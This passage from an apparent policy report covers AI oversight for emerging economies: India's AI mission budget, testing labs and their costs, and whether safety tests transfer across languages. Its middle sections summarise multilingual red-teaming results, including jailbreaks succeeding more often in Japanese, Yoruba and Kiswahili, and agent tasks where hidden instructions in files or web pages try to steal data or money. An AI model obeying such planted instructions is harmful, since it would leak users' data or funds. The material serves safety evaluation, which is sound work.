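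A shared laboratory might also draw skilled people away from the countries it serves. If it were in Nairobi, a good engineer from Lusaka might move there, and Zambia's regulators would receive reports that nobody in their offices could question. Members could reduce this risk by lending staff to the laboratory for a year or two and guaranteeing them a job when they return. They would also need to protect the money for local work, which is half the budget in the invented example and the easier half for a finance ministry to cut. Research networks draw fewer people away because their partners stay in their own countries. But those researchers do not work for the state, so a regulator cannot count on them to repeat a test every time a bank changes its model.

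## The case for adoption and computing power first

Every institution described so far needs money and skilled people that a poor country could instead use to adopt AI. Supporters of putting adoption first argue that such a country loses more by going without AI than from AI's failures. They add that a state with hardly any domestic AI companies has little to oversee, and that owning computers and models would give it more control than any rule it could write for a company in California.

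The view has two versions that lead to very different budgets. The first is rapid adoption of foreign AI, in which the Indian bank from the loan example would rent the American model this year and trust the tests that British and American institutes have run, and the government would spend its money on internet connections and training. The second is self-reliance, in which the government would pay for Indian models and Indian data centres so that no foreign company or state could cut the bank off, but the bank might have to wait or accept a weaker model.

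India is trying both. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* gives the government's aims for its national programme as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India".

### What a year's delay costs

The argument for rapid adoption is about opportunity cost, meaning the benefits a country gives up by waiting. If a hospital in a rich city rejects an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, it still has a radiologist. A rural clinic may have nobody to read them, so the same imperfect tool is worth more there, and patients lose more with each month of delay.

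In a hypothetical example, an AI tool used across a country's rural districts would save 200 lives a year and cause 10 deaths through its mistakes, a net gain of 190 lives. Delaying the tool by a year for testing would lose that year's gain. If the testing halved the deaths from mistakes, it would save 5 lives in each later year, so it would take 38 years to make up for the delay.

That result assumes that the tool works. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it misreads images from the clinics' old machines, and that it would then cause 300 more deaths a year than it prevents, because nurses would send sick people home. Adopting it immediately would save about 27 lives in the first year, on average. Running a three-month trial and adopting the tool only if it works would save 95. Opportunity cost is therefore a good argument against long tests that lead to small improvements, but a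 poor reason to skip a quick check that the tool works locally.

Dias accepts that fighting hunger or ending ethnic violence comes before AI assurance in the poorest countries. But a government too poor to hire testers can hardly afford a data centre either. Dias reports that only 38% of Africans had a stable internet connection in 2024. In many places, better connections would therefore probably do more for adoption than AI chips.

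### Who has the computing power

Supporters of self-reliance start from the fact that few countries own much AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Five American companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

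Dias gives older figures, which put 75% of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15% in China. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. The percentages match a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which measured the clusters' performance rather than their number. The newer estimate relies on customs records and also counts chips outside large clusters, so comparing the two does not show that China's share has fallen.

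The American lead is probably still growing. According to a Taiwanese news report on the newer count (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), the American share of computing power added in the first half of 2026 was 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

Most countries have neither the data centres nor the developers for advanced AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford University analysis that found data centres suited to advanced AI in only 32 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which came third.

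These figures support the claim that most emerging economies have few model developers to oversee, but not that they have little AI to oversee. AI systems used in welfare, hospitals and lending need oversight wherever their developers are based. If rapid adoption succeeded, regulators would have more of these systems to oversee. The shortage of developers matters more to private testing firms because, as Dias points out, local developers could be paying customers.

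### How India divides its money

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gives the breakdown.

| Part of the mission | Billion rupees | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 45.6 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, to develop Indian models | 19.7 | 19.0% |
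| Finance for start-ups | 19.4 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 8.8 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 6.9 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 0.2 | 0.2% |

Overheads and contingency receive five times as much as safety. The safety allocation is about $2.4 million, probably the figure Dias rounds to 2 million. Over five years, that is less than half a million dollars a year, or about a twentieth of what a typical safety institute spends. By December 2024 the ministry had selected eight projects for the safety part of the mission, including one on bias in health care and a toolkit for auditing algorithms.

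India could raise that figure without cutting anything else. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission in 2025–26, then lowered its estimate to 8 billion. The difference is almost 59 times the five-year allocation for safety. Even if the government spends all of the 10 billion it budgeted for 2026–27, it will have used less than a fifth of the mission's total budget in three years. So in India, safety does not really compete with computing for money, though the two may still compete for skilled people, since engineers who test models have less time to build them.

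The computing money mostly pays for subsidised access to GPUs supplied by private companies. The government can cover up to 40% of the cost for projects it approves. High-end chips cost about 150 rupees an hour before any subsidy, according to Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science whose project has support from Amazon's cloud business. Foreign cloud companies charge 325 to 363 rupees an hour for an A100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By November 2025 the scheme had 194 users, including 42 government bodies.

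Most of the subsidy supports self-reliance. The Takshashila Institution finds that over 85% of the more than 11 billion rupees in computing subsidies went to Indian generative models. It describes the money as disbursed, but the sum exceeds the mission's total planned spending through March 2026, so the government had probably promised some of it without yet paying it.

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that India's subsidies wrongly favour computing over data in the country's many languages. Computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, and a chip is nearly worthless after about eight years. The language data is scarcer and gets far less money. The argument is also strong for governance, because testers need that data to write questions in Marathi or Tamil. However, falling prices do not help a country that cannot buy the chips at all.

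By August 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs, nearly four times its original target. That is plenty for research but tiny by the standards of the largest companies. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, enough to match the mission's total every four or five days. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts this year's spending on computing by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or the mission's five-year budget every 16 hours.

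The same pool could support testing at little extra cost. One per cent of it, 380 GPUs, would provide 3.3 million GPU-hours a year. By Dias's figures, that is about 170 times the GPU time Stanford University researchers used to run one broad set of tests on open models.

### Indian models for critical sectors

The government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and speech, and eight are for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

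Some of this work meets needs that foreign companies have neglected. In November 2026 the government launched Chariot-1, which its developers trained from scratch in India. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts that lets a model detect similarities between languages. The alphabet cuts the number of tokens, the pieces a model divides text into, by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's method. Companies usually charge by the token, so this could make the shopkeepers' Marathi documents much cheaper to process.

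The government may soon go beyond subsidies. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November, relying on unnamed officials, that the government was likely to push for Indian models in critical state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace. It could ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. The plan was still under discussion.

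The plan makes sense for defence, because a rented foreign model could expose secrets and its owner could withdraw it during a crisis. The drawback is lower quality. One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, without saying on what test. If the leading model answers 95 questions in 100 correctly, and 80% of its capacity means 80% as many correct answers, the Indian model would answer 76 correctly and make 24 mistakes instead of 5. That error rate might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for checking aircraft maintenance records.

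A model made in India can therefore still be unsafe, and there is direct evidence that local systems need testing. Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system, produced less reliable alerts for young women. IANS's report on the Chariot-1 launch included figures for efficiency and language performance but none for safety.

Self-reliance also makes it harder for the government to judge these models impartially. The government chooses which models to fund, and under the reported plan it would also tell departments to use them. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may also become a part-owner of Sarvam, one of the companies it supports, in return for subsidised computing. An official who has promoted an Indian model for years will be reluctant to announce that it fails. A preference for domestic models is therefore a reason to have independent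 testers sooner.

### How much control ownership gives

Ownership does provide some things that a rule cannot. A foreign company can change a rented model overnight, as in the loan example, while a copy on an Indian computer stays the same until someone in India changes it. Testers can also examine that copy as closely as they like. But the owner still has to find out whether the model treats borrowers fairly.

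A country that owns its computers is still subject to foreign governments' decisions. An American export rule from 2025 would have effectively limited India to about 50,000 advanced GPUs, according to a KPMG partner quoted in Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026). The Trump administration withdrew the rule, but the mission's GPUs alone would now fill three-quarters of that limit. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) argues that American decisions about chip sales to China will also help determine whether India has one source of advanced computing or several.

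Making chips domestically is much more expensive. In July 2026 India's cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for its semiconductor programme (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026), twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, so a country that makes its own chips may still lack the materials, packaging or networking equipment. They add that neither a company's headquarters nor a factory in the country is enough to give its government control.

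A 1% or 2% stake in Sarvam wouldn't give the state control either. The state's power over an Indian company comes mainly from Indian law, so even a self-reliant country needs regulators who can use that law.

Most emerging economies could get much of the benefit at far lower cost by running foreign open-weight models on domestic computers. Dias notes that such models let local developers build suitable products with less money and equipment. A ministry that had downloaded a model could keep its existing services running if it suddenly lost foreign access, though it would still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips and better models.

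### Whether oversight can wait

Some supporters would accept all this and still delay oversight until the country has more AI and more money. Dias calls it a misconception that assurance hinders adoption, and argues that assurance can build the confidence people need to use AI. This is plausible, but the surveys Dias cites measure how much people trust AI, not whether testing changes what they use. The surveys also suggest that the argument applies to only some countries. Trust is already high in Indonesia, Vietnam and Morocco, among others, and people there often rely on AI too much. Assurance in those countries might slow adoption where it should be slower.

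The other objection to waiting is that institutions take years to build. This has been true of laws and standards. Brazil's AI bill has stalled, and work on testing standards has been slow. A small technical team can start much faster, as Britain's institute did. A country in a hurry to adopt AI could therefore hire a few testers later without losing much, but it should start on the law and standards now.

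Contracts are even more urgent. A health ministry that signs a five-year contract without the right to test the software may have to wait five years for that right, or pay to reopen the deal. Including the right costs little, even if the ministry has nobody to run the tests yet.

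## Whether safety tests made elsewhere hold at home

A government that puts adoption first will usually rely on safety tests run by richer countries. This is sensible if a model that behaves well in a British test also behaves well for a Kenyan shopkeeper who writes in Kiswahili. Most countries could then read the published results, share the cost of a few more tests and spend their money elsewhere. But if a model's behaviour changes with the language or the place, each country needs some testers of its own, whether they work for an institute, a regulator or a shared laboratory. The question matters less to supporters of incident response, because they expect tests to miss things anyway.

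*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a test's rigour and its fit with the setting where people will use the results. A foreign test can be very rigorous and still fit badly. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from two exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, both with language comparisons led by Singapore's institute.

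### Chat answers in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first exercise, which the network ran in the months before February 2025. Members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full test set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Members translated all or part of the set from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

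People fluent in each language marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable. A third AI model also judged the answers, but the human mark counted when the two differed. One tested model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. The rate for every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate for English, and French was only about one point behind. On these averages, relying on safety tests done abroad looks fairly safe.

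Jailbreaks were the main exception. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Japanese team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 points and the other by about 14.

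Some of the good scores are also misleading. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and annotators marked many answers harmless because the answers were irrelevant. A model that does not understand a request for help with a crime will pass the test, but it will also be useless to honest customers.

### Agents in nine languages

The network then tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two of them, a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Each agent received 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. The tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

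In 93 of the tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only by refusing. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The other 25 were harmless requests that a careless agent could get wrong, for example by sending private details to the wrong person when two people had the same name.

| Language | Large closed model, tasks passed | Smaller open-weight model, tasks passed |
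|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% |
| Telugu | 33% | 14% |

Averages calculated from the results for each kind of task are about 46% for Japanese and about 23% for Mandarin, far below the figures for chat. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good chat result is weak evidence of how an agent will perform, even in the same language.

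Small differences in the table mean little. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance could produce a gap of about 11 points between two languages, or somewhat less because the tasks were the same. The large model's 9-point drop in Hindi could therefore be noise, but its 24-point drop in Telugu almost certainly is not. The Korean result is also unlikely to be noise. Korea's team compared verdicts on the same tasks in English and Korean. The verdicts differed on 59 tasks, and the English version passed in 50 of them.

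The pass rate also combines safety with competence, because an agent that made mistakes on a harmless task failed too. Hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents were bad at carrying them out. The Canadian team that examined the Farsi results expects agents to become less safe in the language as they get better at it. A reassuring result in a neglected language may therefore not hold for a more capable model.

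The ranking of the two models does carry over, since the large model beat the smaller one in all nine languages. Kenya or India could therefore have used an English test to choose between them, but not to learn how often the chosen agent would fail. The models also differ greatly in size, which makes them easy to rank.

### Other languages and newer models

The models in the first exercise date from 2024, and developers have since closed some of the gaps. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites an early study in which about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili (Kiswahili) got an unsafe response from a 2023 model. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated the work on commercial models in 2026, single-message attacks had largely stopped working, but attacks spread over a conversation still produced harmful responses about 42% to 71% of the time, depending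 on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that companies fixed the weakness that was easy to test.

The gap also varies greatly between models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no gap. A third model, Aya 101, looked far safer in Yoruba than in English, but such a result shows safety only if the model understood the questions. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, warns that a model rated 90% safe in English may comply with 45% to 65% of harmful requests in those languages.

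Researchers have been slow to study the problem. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field's bias towards English was growing. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) describes a large remaining gap in capability and safety between a few dominant languages and the rest.

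Part of the measured gap may come from the tests themselves. According to Onuoha and colleagues, the 2026 replication found that translation quality explained most of the remaining differences between languages. A clumsy translation can make a model look safe because the model misses the point, or unsafe because the harmful intent is no longer obvious. A ministry's results from a translated test therefore reflect both the model and the quality of the translation.

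### How a weak judge distorts a result

Human annotators are slow, so most large tests use an automated judge. In the chat exercise, the judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, which the judge rated acceptable because of the warning.

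The judges were less reliable when scoring agents. The better of two judges disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues found the judges least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. In Kiswahili, the better judge disagreed with humans on 30% of the fraud tasks and 45% of the leak tasks, compared with 12% and 20% in English. The Australian team reports even higher disagreement rates for Mandarin, partly because humans could not score some of the results. Still, Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages and Kiswahili is East African, so the judges are least reliable in the languages of countries that most need cheap scoring.

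Suppose an Indian ministry tests a model in Marathi and a judge scores 1,000 answers, of which 100 really are unsafe. The judge catches 60% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| Answers | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 60 |
| Safe | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 |

The judge flags 15% of answers as unsafe, although only 10% are, and most of its flags are wrong. If a better judge in English caught 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones, it would flag 10.8% at the same true rate. The ministry would wrongly conclude that the model is less safe in Marathi, when the difference comes from the judges' accuracy.

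A simple formula corrects this:

**true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)**

In the example, (15% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 10%) gives the correct 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction needs both error rates, so a single disagreement rate is not enough. The Marathi judge disagrees with the correct label on 130 of 1,000 answers. A judge that labelled every answer safe would disagree on only 100, so it would look more reliable even though it missed every unsafe answer.

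To find the two rates, people have to label a random sample of the answers, including ones the judge passed, because checking only the flagged answers would not reveal the unsafe ones it missed. If they label 500 answers and find about 50 unsafe, they can place the catch rate between roughly 46% and 74% and the false-flag rate between 7% and 13%. The corrected share of unsafe answers could then lie anywhere from about 4% to 16%, even if the judge has scored a huge number of other answers. The 500 human labels alone would give a range of 7% to 13%, so a judge this weak is hardly worth using. With a judge that caught 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, the same sample would narrow the range to about 9% to 11%.

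A ministry also cannot measure a judge's accuracy on one model and reuse the figures for every other model. In one part of the chat exercise, Japanese annotators found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from the first model. The judge caught 41 of these and raised no false alarms, so it reported a rate of about 10% instead of 20%. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. Correcting the second result with the judge's catch rate on the first model would have given an estimate of 5.4%, but the annotators found a rate of 7.5%.

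Human labels also contain errors. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Annotators in the chat exercise could see the judge's verdicts, which may have increased their agreement with the judge. In the agent exercise, the network kept the verdicts separate from the annotation sheets. A country that makes its own labels should do the same, and have at least two people label each answer.

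### How to make a local test

The Indian adaptation of BBQ, the American bias benchmark that leaves out caste, shows how much work a local version takes. BBQ gives a model a short scene with two people and asks a question that the scene does not answer. For example, the scene might describe an older and a younger job applicant, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that keeps choosing the older applicant is relying on a stereotype. Indian researchers adapted the benchmark in four steps that other countries could follow.

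1. **Review the templates.** Some American scenes rely on stereotypes that mean little in India. Reviewers have to remove or rewrite these and write new scenes about caste.
2. **Annotate.** People who know the society check that each scene evokes a stereotype that others really hold, and record which person it targets. Without that record, nobody can tell a prejudiced answer from an ordinary mistake.
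3. **Translate.** The researchers translated their version into seven languages. Grammar can spoil a question at this stage. Hindi verbs often show whether the subject is male or female, so a literal translation of a question about a man and a woman can give away the answer.
4. **Choose new metrics.** Suppose two models each answer 40 questions in 100 wrongly. One picks the lower-caste person in 20 of its mistakes and the other in 38. They are equally accurate, but only the second is prejudiced, so the score has to show the direction of the errors.

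Even careful translators of safety tests start from somebody else's list of harms. Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, had people write test prompts in Hindi instead of translating them. This takes longer and makes results harder to compare with other countries', but the prompts can cover dangers that an American author would not think of.

The network's exercises show problems that translation alone misses. A Malay version of a prompt about forging handwriting used a word that means only "copy", which removed most of the bad intent. A Canadian annotator found that a copyright question no longer made sense, because T. S. Eliot's work was out of copyright in Canada. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, although people may well chat with a model informally.

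*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) adds that people often mix languages, such as Hindi and English, and talk about local politics, religion and institutions. Companies often design and check their safety filters without mixed-language text or these local topics. A test for the bank's shopkeepers should therefore include the mix of Marathi and English that they type.

Tests of agents need more adaptation, because the tools have to match the tasks. For the Hindi version, testers replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indians would recognise. In Telugu, the agents sometimes changed names back into English letters, so the simulated tools could not find them and the task failed. Unless testers read the logs, they can mistake such a failure for a safety problem or even a refusal.

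Before paying for new prompts, a government should check what already exists in its own languages rather than trust the number of languages a dataset lists. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. Some material described as written by native speakers had been machine-translated from English. The datasets had no prompts originally written in Hausa or Swahili about self-harm or sexual content. A Kenyan health ministry checking a counselling chatbot for teenagers would have to start almost from scratch, even though the network has tested agents in Swahili for fraud and leaks.

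Many African languages are not yet ready for safety benchmarks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) considers 15 fully ready and another 10 mostly ready. It classes 33 more as emerging, and the continent's many other languages need more basic resources first.

### What probably carries over

Test results on dangerous technical abilities are the easiest to reuse in another country. If a British test shows that a model can find flaws in widely used software, a criminal in Nairobi can use that ability too, and can write the requests in English. Chemistry and biology are also the same everywhere. But the damage also depends on local conditions, such as whether a power company has updated its software.

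The agent exercise does not test this argument directly. In its cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open models standard hacking puzzles and varied settings such as the amount of text a model could produce, but not the language. The results still give a reason to trust positive findings more than negative ones. Faults in the test computers, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so a better-prepared test might have found abilities that this one missed.

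| Foreign finding | Does it carry over? | What to check at home |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a cyberattack | Probably | Whether important local systems have the same weaknesses |
| The model could not carry out a cyberattack | Less surely, because the test may have been too weak | Whether newer tests agree |
| One model is safer than another | Perhaps, if the difference is large | The ranking, on a small local sample |
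| The model refuses harmful requests in English | Only partly | Local and mixed languages, over several messages |
| The model shows little bias on BBQ | Not for caste or other local divisions | A local bias test |
| A foreign bank's loan system works fairly | No | The local system, with local documents and customers |

Language matters less where a country shares a language with a rich state. Senegal could borrow more from tests in French than Kenya could from tests in English, at least for people who use AI in French. But many Senegalese mainly speak Wolof.

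Some foreign safety tools may also work locally. Canada's team gave the harmful requests from the agent exercise to Granite Guardian, a small model that screens prompts before an agent sees them. It recognised at least 96% of those in Telugu and Farsi, although the agents often complied with them. The team does not report how often the model blocked harmless requests, which a bank would need to know before installing it.

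### What study would settle the rest

Nobody yet knows how well a current model's results on English safety tests predict its behaviour in, say, Marathi, once errors from bad translations and weak judges are removed. Researchers could find out by testing the same ten or so models with three sets of prompts in each language: direct translations, translations adapted to the country, and prompts that local people wrote themselves. They should include long conversations and measure separately whether the model understood the request. At least two people should mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it.

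The study would need about 700 prompts in each set to reliably distinguish a 10% rate of unsafe answers from a 15% rate, more than four times the number of tasks in the agent exercise. Comparing the three sets would show how much of the gap comes from translation and how much from harms the original authors never considered. The researchers should repeat the study when new models appear, since the Farsi result suggests the gap can widen as models improve.

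The study would also need evidence from outside the laboratory, which a regulator could gather by comparing each model's scores with the complaints and wrongful refusals at banks that use it. If scores on English prompts predicted those outcomes well, most countries could borrow tests and check only a small sample at home. If only locally written prompts predicted them, every country with its own major languages would need people to write and update such prompts. If no test of the model predicted them, the money would be better spent on testing the banks' finished systems.

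## What a national testing laboratory does and costs

A country can run the simplest useful tests of AI models in its own languages with an office, laptops, an account with an AI company and people who speak those languages. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires a secure site and scarce specialists. People call both places laboratories, but the second can cost a hundred times as much as the first.

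### One test, from request to report

The Reserve Bank of India might ask a national laboratory whether an American model is safe enough for banks' customer chatbots. To answer, the laboratory could largely follow *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators written by the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

1. Choose the question. "Is it safe?" is too vague to test, so the laboratory and the central bank agree to measure how often the model gives shopkeepers false or harmful advice about borrowing, in ten Indian languages. Before anybody sees an answer, they write down what counts as harmful and what failure rate would make the central bank act.
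2. Find or write the prompts. Staff look at public benchmarks first and read the actual questions. A benchmark is of little use if every leading model already does well on it, or if the model may have seen the questions in training. Here they find nothing suitable, so they write 1,000 prompts and have them translated.
3. Fix the model version and settings. The laboratory records the exact version, which company's computers run it, whether its safety filters are on, and how long it reasons before answering. Two providers can offer the same model with different results, for example because one has compressed it. The laboratory copies the settings that the banks use.
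4. Rehearse. Staff try a handful of prompts and correct unclear instructions. They do this with spare prompts, because adjusting a test on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes.
5. Run the tasks. Software sends the prompts in small batches at first, then all 10,000. It saves every answer, since a score alone cannot reveal that half the Tamil answers broke off in mid-sentence.
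6. Score the answers. Three annotators mark each one against written criteria, and the majority decides.
7. Check a sample by hand. A senior reviewer rereads some of the answers, especially those that split the annotators. If an AI model did the scoring, people have to mark a random sample themselves to measure its errors.
8. Estimate the uncertainty, and report a range with every failure rate.
9. Publish the results with the version, date, settings and known weaknesses. The laboratory keeps some prompts secret so that developers cannot train future models on them.

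The network's guide does not cover how to write new prompts or interpret the results, which are two of the hardest parts of the work. A laboratory working in neglected languages will have to do both.

### How many prompts are enough

If the model fails on 100 of the 1,000 Marathi prompts, its failure rate is 10%, but a different 1,000 prompts would have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

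**margin = 1.96 × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ number of prompts)**

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or about 2 percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 8% and 12%. This test would be enough if the central bank had decided to act at 15%, but the laboratory would need more prompts if the threshold were 11%, which falls within that range.

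Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, and four times as much work for the annotators.

| Prompts per language | Margin at a 10% failure rate | Annotation for ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 150 hours |
| 250 | 3.7 points | 375 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 1,500 hours |
| 4,000 | 0.9 points | 6,000 hours |

A small laboratory could sensibly start with 250 prompts per language and add more only where the result is close to the limit. The formula also holds only if the prompts are independent. A laboratory learns much less from a thousand prompts made by changing the names in 50 templates than from a thousand that people wrote separately.

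### Free tools

A new laboratory can use existing testing software instead of writing its own. The three main parts of *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, are a dataset of prompts with correct answers or marking instructions, a "solver" that puts each prompt to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the result. *Inspect* works with the big companies' models and with open-weight models on the laboratory's own machines, and it can confine an AI agent to an isolated environment. Evaluators write their tests in Python, so the laboratory needs at least one programmer. The institute has also released the working methods behind its own tests in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

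Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Users only need an access key to test a well-known model. According to the foundation, a programmer must first write a short piece of code to connect a bank's own chatbot. Moonshot is therefore a good choice for testing finished systems.

The foundation's parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is gradually adding the tests from its free manual, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The manual covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. It recommends no ready-made benchmark for biased decisions or data leaks, because both depend too much on the particular product, but it explains how to build a test, including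 one with paired applications like those in the loan example.

Researchers use Petri, a tool the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, to explore how a model behaves over a long conversation. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and invents documents and tools, while the model under test responds. Another model scores the conversations and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. When Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 was narrowly rated the lowest-risk. Anthropic called the results very provisional. It has since handed Petri to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, so that people will see the results as neutral.

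These tools are free to download, but a laboratory pays for every answer from a commercial model, and Petri uses three models at once. The laboratory also has to supply local knowledge, because a Petri auditor can imitate a Marathi-speaking shopkeeper only as well as its underlying model can write Marathi.

### A sample budget

The test for the central bank needs 10,000 answers from one model in ten languages. Three annotators spend three minutes each on every answer, for a total of 1,500 hours. The budget below allows 1,000 tokens for each prompt and 1,000 for each answer, at the 2026 prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol given in *LongCapHarness* (2026). The hourly wages are assumptions, and a real laboratory should use local wages instead.

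| Item | Calculation | Cost | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 10 million tokens in at $4 per million, 10 million out at $20 | $240 | Published rates |
| Annotation | 1,500 hours at $8 | $12,000 | Assumed wage |
| Writing and translating prompts | 1,000 hours at $8 | $8,000 | Assumed time and wage |
| Engineer | 240 hours at $25 | $6,000 | Assumed time and wage |
| Total | | $26,240 | |

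Model fees are less than 1% of the total. They would exceed the cost of annotation only if annotators earned less than 16 cents an hour. A model that reasons at length could use 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, which would raise the fees to $2,040, about a sixth of the cost of annotation.

Computing is also cheap for a test of this size. If the banks used an open-weight model, the laboratory could run it on rented chips. Evaluating one small model on *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand users' interests, took 162 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Two-thirds of that time was spent on scoring. *LongCapHarness* lists the rental price of an H100 as $3.85 an hour, so the whole evaluation would cost about $620.

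The best way to save money is therefore to reduce annotators' hours. Two people could mark every answer, and a third could mark only those on which they disagree. If they disagreed on 15% of answers, the work would fall from 1,500 hours to 1,075 without changing any majority verdict. Repeating the test after a model update would also be cheaper, because the prompts already exist. If the laboratory had by then checked that an automated judge was accurate in all ten languages, people could mark only one answer in ten, at a cost of about $1,200.

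The budget leaves out rent, lawyers, managers and the cost of weeks when no tests are ordered. India's safety allocation, just under half a million dollars a year, would pay for about 18 such tests if it were spent on nothing else.

### What large evaluations have cost

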